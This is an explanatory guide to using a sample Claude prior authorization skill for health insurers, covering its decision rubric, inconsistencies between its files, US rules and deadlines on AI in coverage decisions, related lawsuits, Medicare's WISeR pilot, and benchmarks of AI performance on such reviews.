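The instructions forbid Claude to mark a criterion MET without specific evidence, but they don't define NOT_MET or INSUFFICIENT. A workable rule is to use NOT_MET when the record shows that the patient fails the criterion, and INSUFFICIENT when the record doesn't show whether the patient meets it. The choice between these labels affects only which documents the payer asks for under the default rules, but it can determine whether the request is denied under the stricter rules.

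*Subskill 1* works through one criterion for the lung case, "Imaging findings suggest need for tissue diagnosis". It marks this as MET with 95% confidence, based on the nodule's size, its growth from 8 to 12 mm and a PET scan result of 4.2. If the nodule is roughly round, its volume has more than tripled. The PET result measures how much of a radioactive tracer, usually a form of sugar, the nodule absorbed. Cancers often absorb a lot, but infections and inflammation can too.

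The sample folder contains no separate PET report, so the figure of 4.2 has to come from another document, such as the clinical notes. A reviewer should find the sentence and check that it gives the date of the scan. To complete the case, suppose that the plan has two more criteria, both invented here, and that the patient's blood tests were normal:

| Criterion | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
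| Imaging suggests a need for tissue diagnosis | 1.2 cm nodule, growth, PET result of 4.2 | MET |
| The nodule has grown since an earlier scan | 8 mm, then 12 mm six months later | MET |
| Blood tests show no unusual risk of bleeding | Normal clotting results | MET |

ACR's ratings support the same result. For a smoker with a solid nodule that has grown to between 1 and 3 cm, ACR rates both kinds of biopsy "Usually Appropriate" and further scans alone "Usually Not Appropriate". A reviewer can use these ratings as an outside check on whether the result makes medical sense, though they are not the plan's policy.

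The lung case is simple because the patient has to meet every criterion, but many policies contain alternatives. The back scan policy described earlier, for example, accepts either six weeks of unsuccessful therapy or a sign such as leg weakness. If Claude lists both as required, a patient with six weeks of unsuccessful therapy and normal leg strength will appear to fail one. The same mistake is worse with home oxygen, because no single reading can put a patient in both Group I and Group II. The payer should have Claude write out the "and" and "or" between criteria, and mark a set of alternatives as MET when the patient satisfies any one of them.

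### Applying the rubric

Claude now applies the rubric to these findings to reach a recommendation. Anthropic's *Prior Authorization Decision Rubric* uses what it calls lenient mode by default and includes instructions for switching to strict mode:

| Finding | Lenient mode (default) | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's NPI not verified | Pend and ask for credentials | Deny |
| CPT or HCPCS code invalid | Pend and ask for a corrected code | Deny |
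| ICD-10 code invalid | Pend and ask for clarification | Deny |
| No coverage policy found | Pend or continue | Pend or continue |
| Required criterion NOT_MET | Pend and ask for more clinical documents | Deny |
| Required criterion INSUFFICIENT | Pend and ask for the missing document | Pend |
| All required criteria MET | Approve | Approve |
| Unclear | Pend | Pend |

Claude applies the rows in order, first the provider, then the codes, then the criteria. In the lung case, the doctor's placeholder NPI counts as verified. If the codes are valid, all three criteria are MET and Claude recommends approving the biopsy.

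The fixed order could cause delays when a request has several problems. If Claude stops at the first one, the practice might correct a code, wait for an answer and then learn that a scan report is missing. Adding an instruction to finish every check and list all the problems in one letter would avoid this.

The rubric also ignores the confidence scores. A criterion that Claude marks MET at 55% counts the same as one at 95%, unless Claude decides the case is "unclear". Microsoft's similar template for payers calculates an overall score instead. *Automate Prior Authorization with AI Agents* (Mukherjee, Craft-Goins and Borellis, 2026) lists the weights as 40% for coverage criteria, 30% for clinical extraction, 20% for the check for required documents and 10% for the policy match. A weighted total can still hide a low score on one part, so a simpler safeguard is to have a person review any deciding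 criterion with a low score, whatever the total.

### The two files from the first stage

Claude saves its findings in `assessment.json`, which it uses in the second stage, and in the audit report, `audit_justification.md`. The audit report opens with a warning that it is an AI-assisted draft. It lists the evidence for each criterion, the results of the code and NPI checks, any missing documents, the data sources and the times of the review.

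Claude makes two checks too late to affect its recommendation. After applying the rubric and writing the audit report, it compares the file with the documents the policy requires, and then compares the diagnosis codes with those the policy covers. The rubric has no row for an uncovered diagnosis, so Claude could recommend approval and then give notice that the policy doesn't cover the patient's condition. Claude also lists missing documents in the audit report before checking for them. Moving both checks ahead of the rubric, and adding a row for an uncovered main diagnosis, would let the results inform both the recommendation and the report.

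The audit report is also created before a person has made a decision, so the "decision" it records is only Claude's recommendation. If the reviewer later changes the outcome, someone has to make sure the report records the change and the reason. Microsoft's template handles this better because its audit report has a separate section for clinicians' overrides.

### Human confirmation and the letter

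Between the stages, Claude displays the prompt "Ready to proceed to Subskill 2? (Y/N)". According to the README, the explanatory file Anthropic includes with the skill, a professional reviews the evidence at this point. However, the reviewer can type Y without opening any documents.

In the second stage, Claude presents the recommendation and the reviewer has to confirm, reject or override it. The rubric allows these overrides:

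- from pend to approve, if the practice has sent sufficient documents
- from pend to deny, with a clinical justification
- from approve to deny or pend, with a justification

The rubric has no rule for overriding a recommended denial. This doesn't matter in lenient mode, because Claude never recommends a denial there. A payer that switches to strict mode needs to add rules for changing a denial to an approval or a pend, or Claude might treat the denial as final. The README lets users override any recommendation, but Claude consults the rubric.

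After the reviewer decides, Claude writes `decision.json` and a letter to the provider. An approval letter contains an authorization number, the dates it is valid and any limits. A pend letter lists the documents the payer needs and the deadline for sending them. A denial letter gives specific reasons, policy references and the right to appeal.

Claude generates the authorization number, but the skill has no connection to the payer's claims system. If nobody enters the number there, the hospital could perform an approved biopsy and then have its claim denied for lack of authorization. The claims system should issue the number instead. The letter also needs to give the approved procedure's code, since "lung biopsy" could mean either of the two routes.

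### Changing one fact at a time

The approved lung case becomes more useful as a test when a reviewer changes one fact and runs it again. If Claude follows the rubric, the results should be:

| Change | Finding | Lenient mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The practice submits code 32405 | Invalid procedure code | Pend | Deny |
| The CT report is missing | Two criteria INSUFFICIENT | Pend | Pend |
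| The search finds no policy | No coverage policy | Pend or continue | Pend or continue |
| The nodule has measured 12 mm for two years | Growth criterion NOT_MET | Pend | Deny |

**Invalid code.** Until 2021, practices used code 32405 for a needle biopsy of the lung. CPT Assistant's *Reporting Lung Biopsy With Imaging Guidance (32408)* (2021) explains that 32408 replaced it. Submitting the old code is a clerical error and doesn't change the patient's need for a biopsy. A pend lets the practice correct the code. The reviewer shouldn't simply substitute 32408, because that code is also wrong if the doctor plans to go through the airways.

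The new code already includes imaging guidance, so a practice can't report 77012, the code for CT guidance, alongside it. Claude would probably miss this conflict because both codes are valid and it checks them separately.

If the CT report is missing, the clinical notes may still say that the nodule grew from 8 to 12 mm. Claude could accept that sentence as evidence and approve the request, because nothing in the instructions requires the measurements to come from a radiology report. The payer has to decide whether a doctor's note is enough. If it isn't, Claude should mark both imaging criteria INSUFFICIENT and ask for "the CT reports showing both measurements", because a general request for "additional clinical documentation" could bring back the same notes.

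When no policy covers the requested service, a search may still find policies with similar titles. For a lung nodule biopsy, it may find Medicare's national policy on screening for lung cancer with low-dose CT, which CMS's *National Coverage Determination (NCD)* page dates to February 2015. It may also find a policy on molecular tests for lung nodules after an examination of the airways, listed in Noridian's *Local Coverage Determinations (LCDs) Finalized* (2024). Neither covers the biopsy, so Claude should check that a policy covers the requested service before taking any criteria from it.

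If the reviewer continues without a policy, Claude has no criteria to check. The rubric, read literally, then permits an approval, because the patient hasn't failed any criterion. "Pend or continue" is too vague for this situation. The payer could replace it with an instruction to stop until the reviewer supplies the plan's own criteria or sends the case to a clinician.

Suppose instead that scans two years apart both show a 12 mm nodule, so the patient clearly fails the invented growth criterion. In lenient mode, Claude still asks for more documents, although none are missing and the practice can only resend the same reports. In strict mode, Claude recommends a denial.

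A physician should review this case and decide, because neither response is quite right. For a smoker whose nodule has been stable for two years, ACR's experts disagreed about whether a needle biopsy was appropriate, and they rated a biopsy through the airways "Usually Not Appropriate". This patient also has a PET result of 4.2, which might justify the biopsy even without growth.

### Lenient and strict modes

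Lenient mode protects patients from denials caused by simple mistakes. Some could be Claude's own, such as a failed lookup that makes a valid code seem invalid. In lenient mode, an error like that means a phone call for the practice and a delay for the patient, but in strict mode it could lead to a denial unless the reviewer notices it first.

Most mistaken denials would probably stand, because patients and providers appeal only a small share of them. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, describe a growing number of reports of AI-assisted blanket denials. Insurers have faced class action lawsuits and congressional investigations as a result, and important providers have left their networks. Before turning strict mode on, a payer also needs to establish whether it may legally deny requests automatically.

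Still, strict mode has an advantage when a patient clearly doesn't qualify. A denial gives the doctor a reason to respond to and lets the patient appeal, while a pend does neither and can keep a practice looking for documents that wouldn't change the result. Pending these requests also makes a payer's denial rate look lower than it should, because some practices will give up before the payer decides.

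A payer can edit each row separately, so it can use different modes for different problems. Clerical problems, such as an old code or an unverified NPI, are good reasons to pend a request, as is a missing document if Claude names it. An unmet criterion should go to a clinician and not lead by default to a denial or another request for documents. Microsoft's template also recommends only approvals and pends by default, and it requires a clinician to accept or override each recommendation with a written reason. Mukherjee and colleagues present this design as a response to new state laws on AI in prior authorization.

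To switch to strict mode, a payer has to edit more than the rubric's instructions cover. The rubric lists the outcomes in both its table and its numbered steps. The instructions have the payer change the table and the third step, but the first two steps would still lead to a pend for an unverified provider or an invalid code. *Subskill 1* also includes messages telling the user to expect a pend in those cases. Unless the payer changes all of these, Claude will be working from contradictory rules.

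### Conflicting instructions in the skill

Even without any edits, the files disagree about what happens when a check fails:

| File | Result of a failed check |
|---|---|
| `SKILL.md`, the main instruction file | Automatic denial for an unverified provider, an invalid code or an unmet criterion |
| `rubric.md` | Pend by default, with denial only in strict mode |
| *Subskill 1* | Pend for an unverified provider or an invalid code |
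| `README.md` | No recommended denials in the default mode |

The main file is the only one that differs. It also describes parts of the rubric that don't exist, including pseudocode and an example of an "auto-approval mode", so its summary was probably written for a different version. The mismatch has lasted for some time. Copies of Anthropic's main file that the directories Playbooks and SkillsCat carried in April and July 2026 have the same summary, and Vibe Index dates the skill's last update to 16 January 2026. Anthropic may have corrected the original since, so a payer should check the version it downloads.

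Claude will probably follow the rubric, because *Subskill 1* has Claude read it before making any recommendation and warns against using outdated rules. But Claude reads the main file first, and that file includes a sample message saying that a failed NPI check "will result in automatic DENY per policy". A reviewer could see that message and then get a recommendation to pend.

People are likely to start with the README, as Anthropic's tutorial advises, while Claude starts with the main file. A manager could therefore approve the project believing that Claude never recommends denials, even though the main file's instructions include recommending them. The two files also differ on approvals. The main file advertises time savings and "auto-approval for 40-60% of clear-cut cases", while the README requires a person to act on every decision.

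The safest fix is to delete the summary and the sample message from the main file, so that the rubric is the only source of decision rules. The payer can then test this by running an invented request with an unverified doctor several times. Every run should end in a pend, and no message during a run should mention a denial.

### Errors that can survive the procedure

The policy search covers only Medicare, and the rubric doesn't check whether a policy applies to the member's type of insurance. Claude can therefore find a Medicare policy, mark every criterion MET and recommend approving a request from someone whose employer's plan has different rules. A notice that policies may differ appears in every case, both during the search and at the top of the audit report, so reviewers will soon stop reading it. With a field for the type of insurance, Claude could stop the review whenever the policy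 and the plan don't match.

**Claude may list a secondary diagnosis as uncovered.** Suppose the lung patient's request lists R91.1 (a single lung nodule) and J44.9 (chronic lung disease). The policy covers a biopsy for the nodule but doesn't mention chronic lung disease. When Claude sorts the codes into covered and uncovered groups, J44.9 goes in the uncovered group. This is harmless because the lung disease is background information, not the reason for the biopsy. The instructions have Claude confirm that the main diagnosis is covered, but the intake form doesn't identify which diagnosis that is. If the list of covered codes comes back empty, as it may when the codes are in a separate article, even R91.1 will appear uncovered.

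Claude can quote the record accurately and still misjudge whether it satisfies a criterion. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on simulated healthcare paperwork, including 25 payer reviews that ran from intake to a final determination. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the payer reviews, passing 41.3% of its attempts. An attempt passed only if both the actions and the written work were acceptable, so some failed attempts may have included the right decision. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study and may do better.

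How the agents failed is more useful to a reviewer than their score. A common failure across all the tasks was that an agent saw the relevant evidence but applied the criterion wrongly. In 13.2% of failed attempts, the agent misread the wording of the rule, and in 18.7% it skipped a required step. Opening the source of each quotation won't catch a misapplied criterion, because the quotation is correct. The reviewer has to compare the evidence with the criterion's exact words.

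When Chen and colleagues removed the handbook of procedures, GPT-5.5's success rate on payer reviews fell from 32.0% to 17.3%, which suggests that clear written instructions are worth the effort. When they gave an agent all 25 payer reviews in one session, GPT-5.5 passed 2.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 1.3%. The agents opened many cases at once and left most unfinished, so a payer should start a new session for every request.

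In lenient mode, a request with an unmet criterion is pended every time the practice submits it. Claude may not recognize a resubmission, because it creates a new request number for each review. According to AcademyHealth (2026), Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care and marketplace plans have had to decide standard requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours since January 2026, but the rubric includes no deadline. The payer can add its own case number, the date the request arrived and a count of earlier pends. After one pend, a clinician should decide the request using whatever documents have arrived.

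Human review can become a formality in which the reviewer accepts every recommendation, even without a language model. IntuitionLabs (2026) cites a ProPublica investigation that found Cigna's doctors used an algorithm to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, too little time to open a patient's file. With the skill in lenient mode, the same habit would produce mistaken approvals and needless pends instead of denials, and mistaken approvals are less likely to lead to complaints that would reveal the problem.

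The skill makes it easy to accept Claude's recommendations without checking them, because reviewers have to write a justification only when they change an approval. A payer can make accepting one take some work too by asking the reviewer to enter the page that supports each deciding criterion before Claude will finalize the approval. For a sample of requests, the reviewer could also mark the criteria before seeing Claude's answers. If reviewers often disagree with Claude on that sample but almost never on ordinary requests, they probably aren't checking its recommendations on the ordinary ones.

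## Who must decide, how fast and with what explanation

A payer whose reviewers accept every recommendation without opening the record risks breaking the law as well as making mistakes. The law sets who can deny a request, how long the payer can take, and what the payer must tell the patient and the provider.

### Who can deny a request in Medicare Advantage

Before a Medicare Advantage plan denies a request because the care isn't medically necessary, a physician or other appropriate health professional must review it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization determinations* requires this person to have a current, unrestricted US license and enough expertise for the decision, including knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria. The review requirement also covers partial denials, such as approving six therapy visits when the doctor asked for twelve, but not full approvals.

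In February 2024, CMS told plans that they may use algorithms or AI to assist with coverage decisions if the result follows the same rules as any other decision. Dobson explains that these rules require the plan to consider the individual patient's circumstances. An algorithm does not comply if it decides from a larger data set instead of the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations or the clinical notes.

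CMS gave two examples. In the first, reported by the AAMC, the association of US medical schools, a plan can't use AI to decide whether to cover a hospital admission without considering factors specific to the patient. In the second, reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *CMS*, software may predict how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, but the plan can't end coverage on the prediction alone.

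Claude reads the patient's own documents when it follows the skill, so it avoids the most obvious version of this problem. But a clinician who denies a request after reading only `assessment.json` relies on Claude's summary of those documents. If the summary omits the therapy discharge note, the decision no longer reflects the patient's circumstances. The clinician should open the record before every denial.

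### State laws on AI in coverage decisions

Several states have passed their own limits on AI in these decisions:

| Law | In force since | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software can't deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system can't make an adverse decision, in whole or in part |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software can't deny, delay or modify care |
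| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | An algorithm can't be the only basis for a medical necessity denial |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must personally review each medical necessity denial |

California's law requires a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues to make the decision. The software must consider the patient's own history and can't rely only on group data. Payers must review how well the software performs and let regulators inspect it.

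The word "delay" could affect the skill's default lenient mode, because a pend postpones care. A California reviewer who accepts Claude's pends without reading them is arguably letting software delay care. A request for a specific missing document is easier to defend than a pend when the patient clearly fails a criterion.

Texas may be the hardest of these states for the skill, because "in part" could cover a denial that Claude recommends and a clinician then accepts. A cautious payer there could have Claude gather the evidence for each criterion but recommend only approvals.

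None of these laws binds Medicare Advantage plans. According to the full text of CMS-0057-F (Federal Register, 2024), federal standards override state law for those plans, except on licensing and solvency. A California insurer could therefore have to follow SB 1120 for its commercial members but only the federal rules for its Medicare Advantage members.

Federal officials have also tried to override state AI laws in general. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so payers must keep following these laws unless Congress or a court sets them aside.

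### Whether strict mode is lawful

If a payer switched to strict mode, removed the human confirmation and let the software issue medical necessity denials by itself, the legal position would depend on the patient's coverage:

| Coverage | Could software deny alone? |
|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | No, a licensed professional must review the request first |
| Medicaid managed care | No, federal rules require a person with appropriate expertise to decide |
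| Commercial insurance | Not in the five states above; elsewhere it depends on state law |
| Self-funded employer plan | Federal law doesn't clearly forbid it, but the plan's own documents may |

In a self-funded plan, the employer pays for care itself and usually hires an insurer to handle the paperwork. Federal law exempts these plans from most state insurance rules. It requires them to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a denial based on medical judgment, but does not specify who makes the first decision.

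With the confirmation step in place, a Medicare Advantage plan can use strict mode if a qualified professional reviews each recommended medical necessity denial before the plan issues it. The skill doesn't enforce this review, because anyone who can run it can confirm a decision. The plan should send these recommended denials to a separate queue and record the professional's name, license and reasons.

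An invalid code also leads to a recommended denial in strict mode, but it may not raise a question of medical necessity. If it doesn't, the clinician requirement wouldn't apply. The plan would still owe the patient a notice and a chance to appeal, because it would be denying coverage. Asking the practice to correct the code is simpler for everyone.

### Decision deadlines since January 2026

CMS-0057-F set new deadlines for most of the payers it covers, starting in January 2026. The Federal Register gives these limits for services and equipment, but not drugs:

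| Payer | Urgent request | Standard request |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 72 hours | 7 calendar days |
| Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program | 72 hours | 7 calendar days |
| Plans on the federal marketplace | 72 hours | 15 days |

These are maximums, and a plan must decide sooner if the patient's condition requires it. CMS (2024) confirms in its summary of the rule that marketplace plans are exempt from the new deadlines, although AcademyHealth includes them in the seven-day group. Marketplace plans follow an older regulation, which also covers most employer plans.

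State law can shorten the limit for Medicaid. NHeLP (2025), a health law organization, notes that if a state requires its traditional Medicaid program to decide standard requests in three days, that is the deadline. Medicare Advantage plans have shorter limits for drugs that clinicians administer, with 72 hours for a standard request and 24 hours for an urgent one.

Older copies of the regulations are still easy to find. FindLaw, for example, has a version from January 2025 that gives Medicare Advantage plans 14 days for a standard request. That limit now applies only to services that don't need prior authorization. If Claude looks up the deadline on the web, the reviewer should check the date of the text it found.

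A request counts as urgent if the standard wait could seriously jeopardize the patient's life, health or ability to regain maximum function. A Medicare Advantage plan must treat a request as urgent when a doctor indicates that it meets this standard. The payer should therefore add an urgency field to the skill's intake form and have staff check it as soon as a request arrives.

The deadlines affect how fast plans decide but not how accurately. AcademyHealth points out that a plan could comply by denying the same requests in 72 hours instead of two weeks. It cites a 2022 federal audit in which 13% of the Medicare Advantage denials reviewed were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. As of August 2026, nobody had published an evaluation of the new deadlines.

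### A pend does not stop the clock

CMS's *Prior Authorization API* lists three permitted responses to a request: approve it, deny it with a specific reason, or ask for more information. A payer that asks for more information, which is called a pend, must still give the patient a decision by the original deadline unless it has grounds for an extension.

The time limit starts when the payer receives the request, even if documents are missing. CCHP, a California health plan, states this in its policy for Medicaid members and people who have both Medicare and Medicaid.

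A Medicare Advantage plan can extend the deadline by up to 14 days in only three situations:

- The patient asks for the extension.
- The plan needs medical evidence from a provider outside its network, and that evidence could change a decision to deny.
- The circumstances are extraordinary or otherwise non-routine.

In the last two situations, the extension must also be in the patient's interest. The plan must tell the patient in writing why it needs more time and explain the right to file an expedited grievance. *Timeframes and notice requirements for expedited organization determinations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also allows extensions of up to 14 days for urgent requests.

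A Medicaid managed care plan can extend a standard deadline if the patient or provider asks, or if the plan can justify its need for more information and show that the delay is in the patient's interest.

If a Medicare Advantage or Medicaid managed care plan misses the deadline, the delay generally counts as a denial, which the patient can appeal. In lenient mode, a second or third pend could therefore turn into a denial that no clinician has reviewed.

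### One MRI request on a calendar

Suppose the practice in the back scan example sends its MRI request without the therapy discharge note. The Medicare Advantage plan receives it at 4 p.m. on Thursday, 7 May 2026:

| Date | What the plan does |
|---|---|
| Thursday 7 May | Claude marks the therapy requirement INSUFFICIENT. The reviewer asks the practice for the discharge note by Monday. |
| Saturday 9 and Sunday 10 May | Nothing, but both days count toward the deadline. |
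| Monday 11 May | The note hasn't arrived, so staff call the practice and the therapy clinic. |
| Tuesday 12 May | The file goes to a clinician, with or without the note. |
| Thursday 14 May | This is the last day to notify the patient of the decision. |

If the note arrives on Tuesday, the clinician can approve the scan that day. If it never arrives, the clinician has to decide from the available documents, and any denial should name the missing note.

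The plan can extend the deadline to 28 May if the clinic is outside its network and the note could prevent a denial. A slow reply from a clinic in the network isn't normally grounds for an extension. The patient could also ask for the extra time.

If the doctor had marked the request as urgent, the plan would have had to decide by 4 p.m. on Sunday, 10 May, so the reviewer's Monday deadline for the note would have been too late. A marketplace plan would have had until 22 May to decide the standard request.

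The payer should count these days from the request's arrival date in its own system, because rerunning the skill when the note arrives could make a nearly due request look new.

### What the notices must contain

A Medicare Advantage plan must explain a denial to both the provider and the patient. CMS-0057-F requires the plan to give the provider a specific reason, whether by portal, fax, email, mail or phone. An older rule requires it to give the patient a written notice. The skill writes only the provider's letter, so the plan has to produce the patient's notice separately.

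CMS chose not to define "specific reason", but Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs* (2024) quotes its examples. The payer could cite the relevant plan provision or coverage criteria, describe how the documents are inadequate, or explain why the service isn't necessary. It could also point to claims showing that the patient has already had a similar service.

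If the plan denied the MRI with the reason "medical necessity not established," the practice would learn almost nothing. A more useful reason would be, "The plan covers this scan after six weeks of physical therapy without improvement. We received the evaluation of 10 March but no record of later visits." The practice would then know at once that it needs the discharge note.

The patient's notice must use approved language that is readable and understandable. It must also:

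- give the specific reasons for the denial
- inform the patient of the right to ask the plan to reconsider
- describe the standard and expedited ways to do that, and the rest of the appeal process

Because this notice has approved wording, a plan shouldn't have Claude write it from scratch. It is safer to have Claude draft only the reason, check that against the clinician's decision, and insert it into the plan's standard form. Some patients will also need the notice in another language.

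When a payer approves a request, it must tell the provider the date or circumstance that ends the authorization. The skill's approval letter already includes dates.

### nH Predict and PxDx

Two lawsuits test whether a human review was real. The first concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, November 2023) reports on a proposed class action that could involve thousands of people in 21 states. The plaintiffs allege that the program is flawed, that UnitedHealthcare used it to deny care to Medicare Advantage patients, and that staff were under pressure to follow its predictions. UnitedHealth says the program is a guide to the care a patient may need and doesn't make coverage decisions, which the company says it bases on Medicare's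 criteria and the terms of the plan.

The 90% error rate often cited in social media posts about the case comes from the complaint and refers to the share of appeals that patients won. Few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases, so the figure doesn't show that 90% of all denials were wrong.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims in the UnitedHealth AI-denial lawsuit because Medicare law overrode them, but let the contract claims continue. Those claims depend partly on plan documents that said clinical staff or physicians would make coverage decisions. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, reported in September 2026 in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the plaintiffs had forced UnitedHealth to turn over internal information. Neither development establishes whether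 the allegations are true.

The other case is about PxDx, the Cigna system behind the denials that took doctors an average of 1.2 seconds each. PxDx compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna covers it, and doctors then sign off on the mismatches in batches. The plaintiffs argue this wasn't the individual review their plans promised. Cigna says PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, low-cost services. It also says PxDx reviews claims after patients have had the care, so the system doesn't stop anyone from getting treated.

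In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed part of the case and allowed the rest to proceed. As in the UnitedHealth case, the wording of the plans mattered, because it gave medical necessity decisions to a medical director.

nH Predict makes a forecast, PxDx matches codes, and Claude reads documents, but a payer using any of them could face the same question about what its human reviewers did. Before adopting the skill, a payer should check what its plan documents promise about who decides. It should also record which documents each reviewer opened and how long the review took. The payer could use those records to defend a careful review, but they could also show a court that a review wasn't careful.

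### WISeR, Medicare's own test

Traditional Medicare has used prior authorization sparingly, with about one decision a year for every 50 beneficiaries, according to AcademyHealth. But since 1 January 2026, patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed approval for selected services under a CMS pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. Private technology companies review the requests with the help of AI.

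*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) counts 41 services on the list. They include steroid injections, nerve stimulation, some back and neck surgery, and skin substitutes, which are bandage-like products for wounds. Spending on skin substitutes shows why CMS wanted more control. Traditional Medicare spent about $250 million on them in 2019. By 2024 it was spending more than $10 billion a year, according to AcademyHealth, while private plans that restricted the products spent about 93% less on similar patients.

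The most disputed part of the design is how CMS pays the companies. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* cites a Government Accountability Office finding that CMS calculates their pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim." A company can therefore earn a share of the savings when Medicare doesn't pay.

CMS added two safeguards. A human clinician must review every denial, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The loss of payment can only happen when someone appeals. Patients and providers appeal about one in nine denials in Medicare Advantage. If the rate in WISeR is similar, companies would keep their payment for most mistaken denials.

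Neprash and Barnett published the first major study of WISeR in *JAMA* in October 2026. According to Levin-Scherz's summary, use of epidural steroid injections in the six states fell by about 15% relative to other states during the first six months. Use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%, and use of services outside the program did not change significantly. The health records used in the study also included people without Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

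This is good evidence that WISeR reduced use of the targeted services, but it doesn't show whether patients needed the care they missed. The study also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring approval at all. Medicare's earlier approval program for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides cut spending on those rides by 77%, according to AcademyHealth. Some practices may have stopped requesting approval, which would reduce use without producing a denial or an appeal.

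**Problems and criticism.** In June, CBS News published *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records about the program. Cohen (2026) writes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that about 1,000 pages of these records show widespread delays and denials, "operational chaos" and reports of patient harm. EFF is CMS's opponent in court, and the reports of harm don't show how common it was.

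CMS's own letters are stronger evidence. Hanson reports that between January and March the agency confronted four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it questioned. EFF published the letters in October. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) argue that the letters show the need for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government.

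CMS replied that clinicians determine any recommendation not to pay and that WISeR doesn't change Medicare's coverage or payment policy, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). That addresses the fear that software alone denies care but not the backlogs, since a patient can wait weeks for a clinician to decide under the same rules.

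Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data on WISeR in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). In July, the Senate defeated their attempt to end the program in a party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). CMS plans a six-year evaluation with comparison states. To learn whether the reviews are accurate, evaluators will need to check a sample of denied requests against Medicare's rules, including denials that nobody appealed.

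## Testing prior authorization reviews before relying on them

Anthropic claims in the main file of its sample skill that the skill can automatically approve 40–60% of clear-cut cases and cut review time from 30–60 minutes to under 5. Anthropic cites no data for either figure, and the file gives no error rate. Both figures are best read as targets that a payer has to test for itself.

The 5-minute figure probably describes how long Claude takes to run, and it includes no time for a reviewer to open the patient's record. The 30-minute starting point is also uncertain, since reviews "can take hours" according to Anthropic's launch announcement. Going from 30 minutes to 5 would save 83% of the time. In the randomized trial of Duke's chart-review tool, staff who checked the tool's answers saved 38%, though on a different and shorter task.

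The 40–60% automatic approval figure could be a share of all requests or only of clear-cut ones. If it covers only clear-cut requests, and those are half of a payer's total, only 20–30% of all requests would be approved automatically. A payer would have to remove the skill's human confirmation step to get any automatic approvals.

### What the launch benchmarks measured

Anthropic cited two benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, for Claude Opus 4.5. Neither includes a coverage decision.

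MedAgentBench, from Stanford, has 300 tasks that physicians wrote for a simulated record system with 100 patient profiles. Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) note in *HealthAdminBench* that these tasks include ordering laboratory tests and reviewing notes, but not work like prior authorization, which involves outside systems and exchanges of documents. TokenRing's *Anthropic's New Specialized Healthcare Tiers* (2026) reports that Claude scored 92.3% on the benchmark, but it is a weak source because it also describes the model as fine-tuned on medical data, which Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention. A high score would suggest that Claude can find facts in a record, but it wouldn't show whether Claude applies a policy correctly or notices that a document is missing.

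In the other benchmark, MedCalc-Bench, a model reads a description of a patient and calculates a medical score, such as one that estimates the risk of bleeding. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) lists Anthropic's own result for Opus 4.5 as 61.3%, with extended reasoning and Python code execution. This task is closer to coverage review, because the model has to extract facts and apply a fixed rule, but it also has to remember the rule. When Krohn-Grimberghe gave another model, GLM-4.6V, the formula for each score, its accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. In coverage review, the payer supplies its policy, so much of the difficulty of MedCalc-Bench doesn't apply.

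Many of the benchmark's official answers are also wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 27% of those in the test set are mistaken or impossible to calculate. The benchmark's creators used GPT-4 to extract the facts behind the answers, and in one case it may have confused hemoglobin with albumin. Ye and colleagues found that the original answers lowered leading models' measured accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. They think Anthropic probably used those answers, so the 61.3% may understate what Opus 4.5 could do.

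Some of the descriptions lacked a value needed to calculate the score, but the official answer was still a number. Ye and colleagues changed the correct answer in those cases to "N/A". A payer's test needs the same option, because a reviewer often has to recognize that the documents don't contain enough information to decide.

### Studies of coverage decisions

The study closest to a payer's review is *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* (Seo, Kim and Kim, 2026). It gave six models South Korea's national coverage rules for drugs against three gynecologic cancers and had them judge 222 invented cases. One third of the cases met the rules, one third failed them, and one third lacked a fact needed to decide. Two nurse practitioners, a physician and a nurse who reviews coverage requests checked the answer key.

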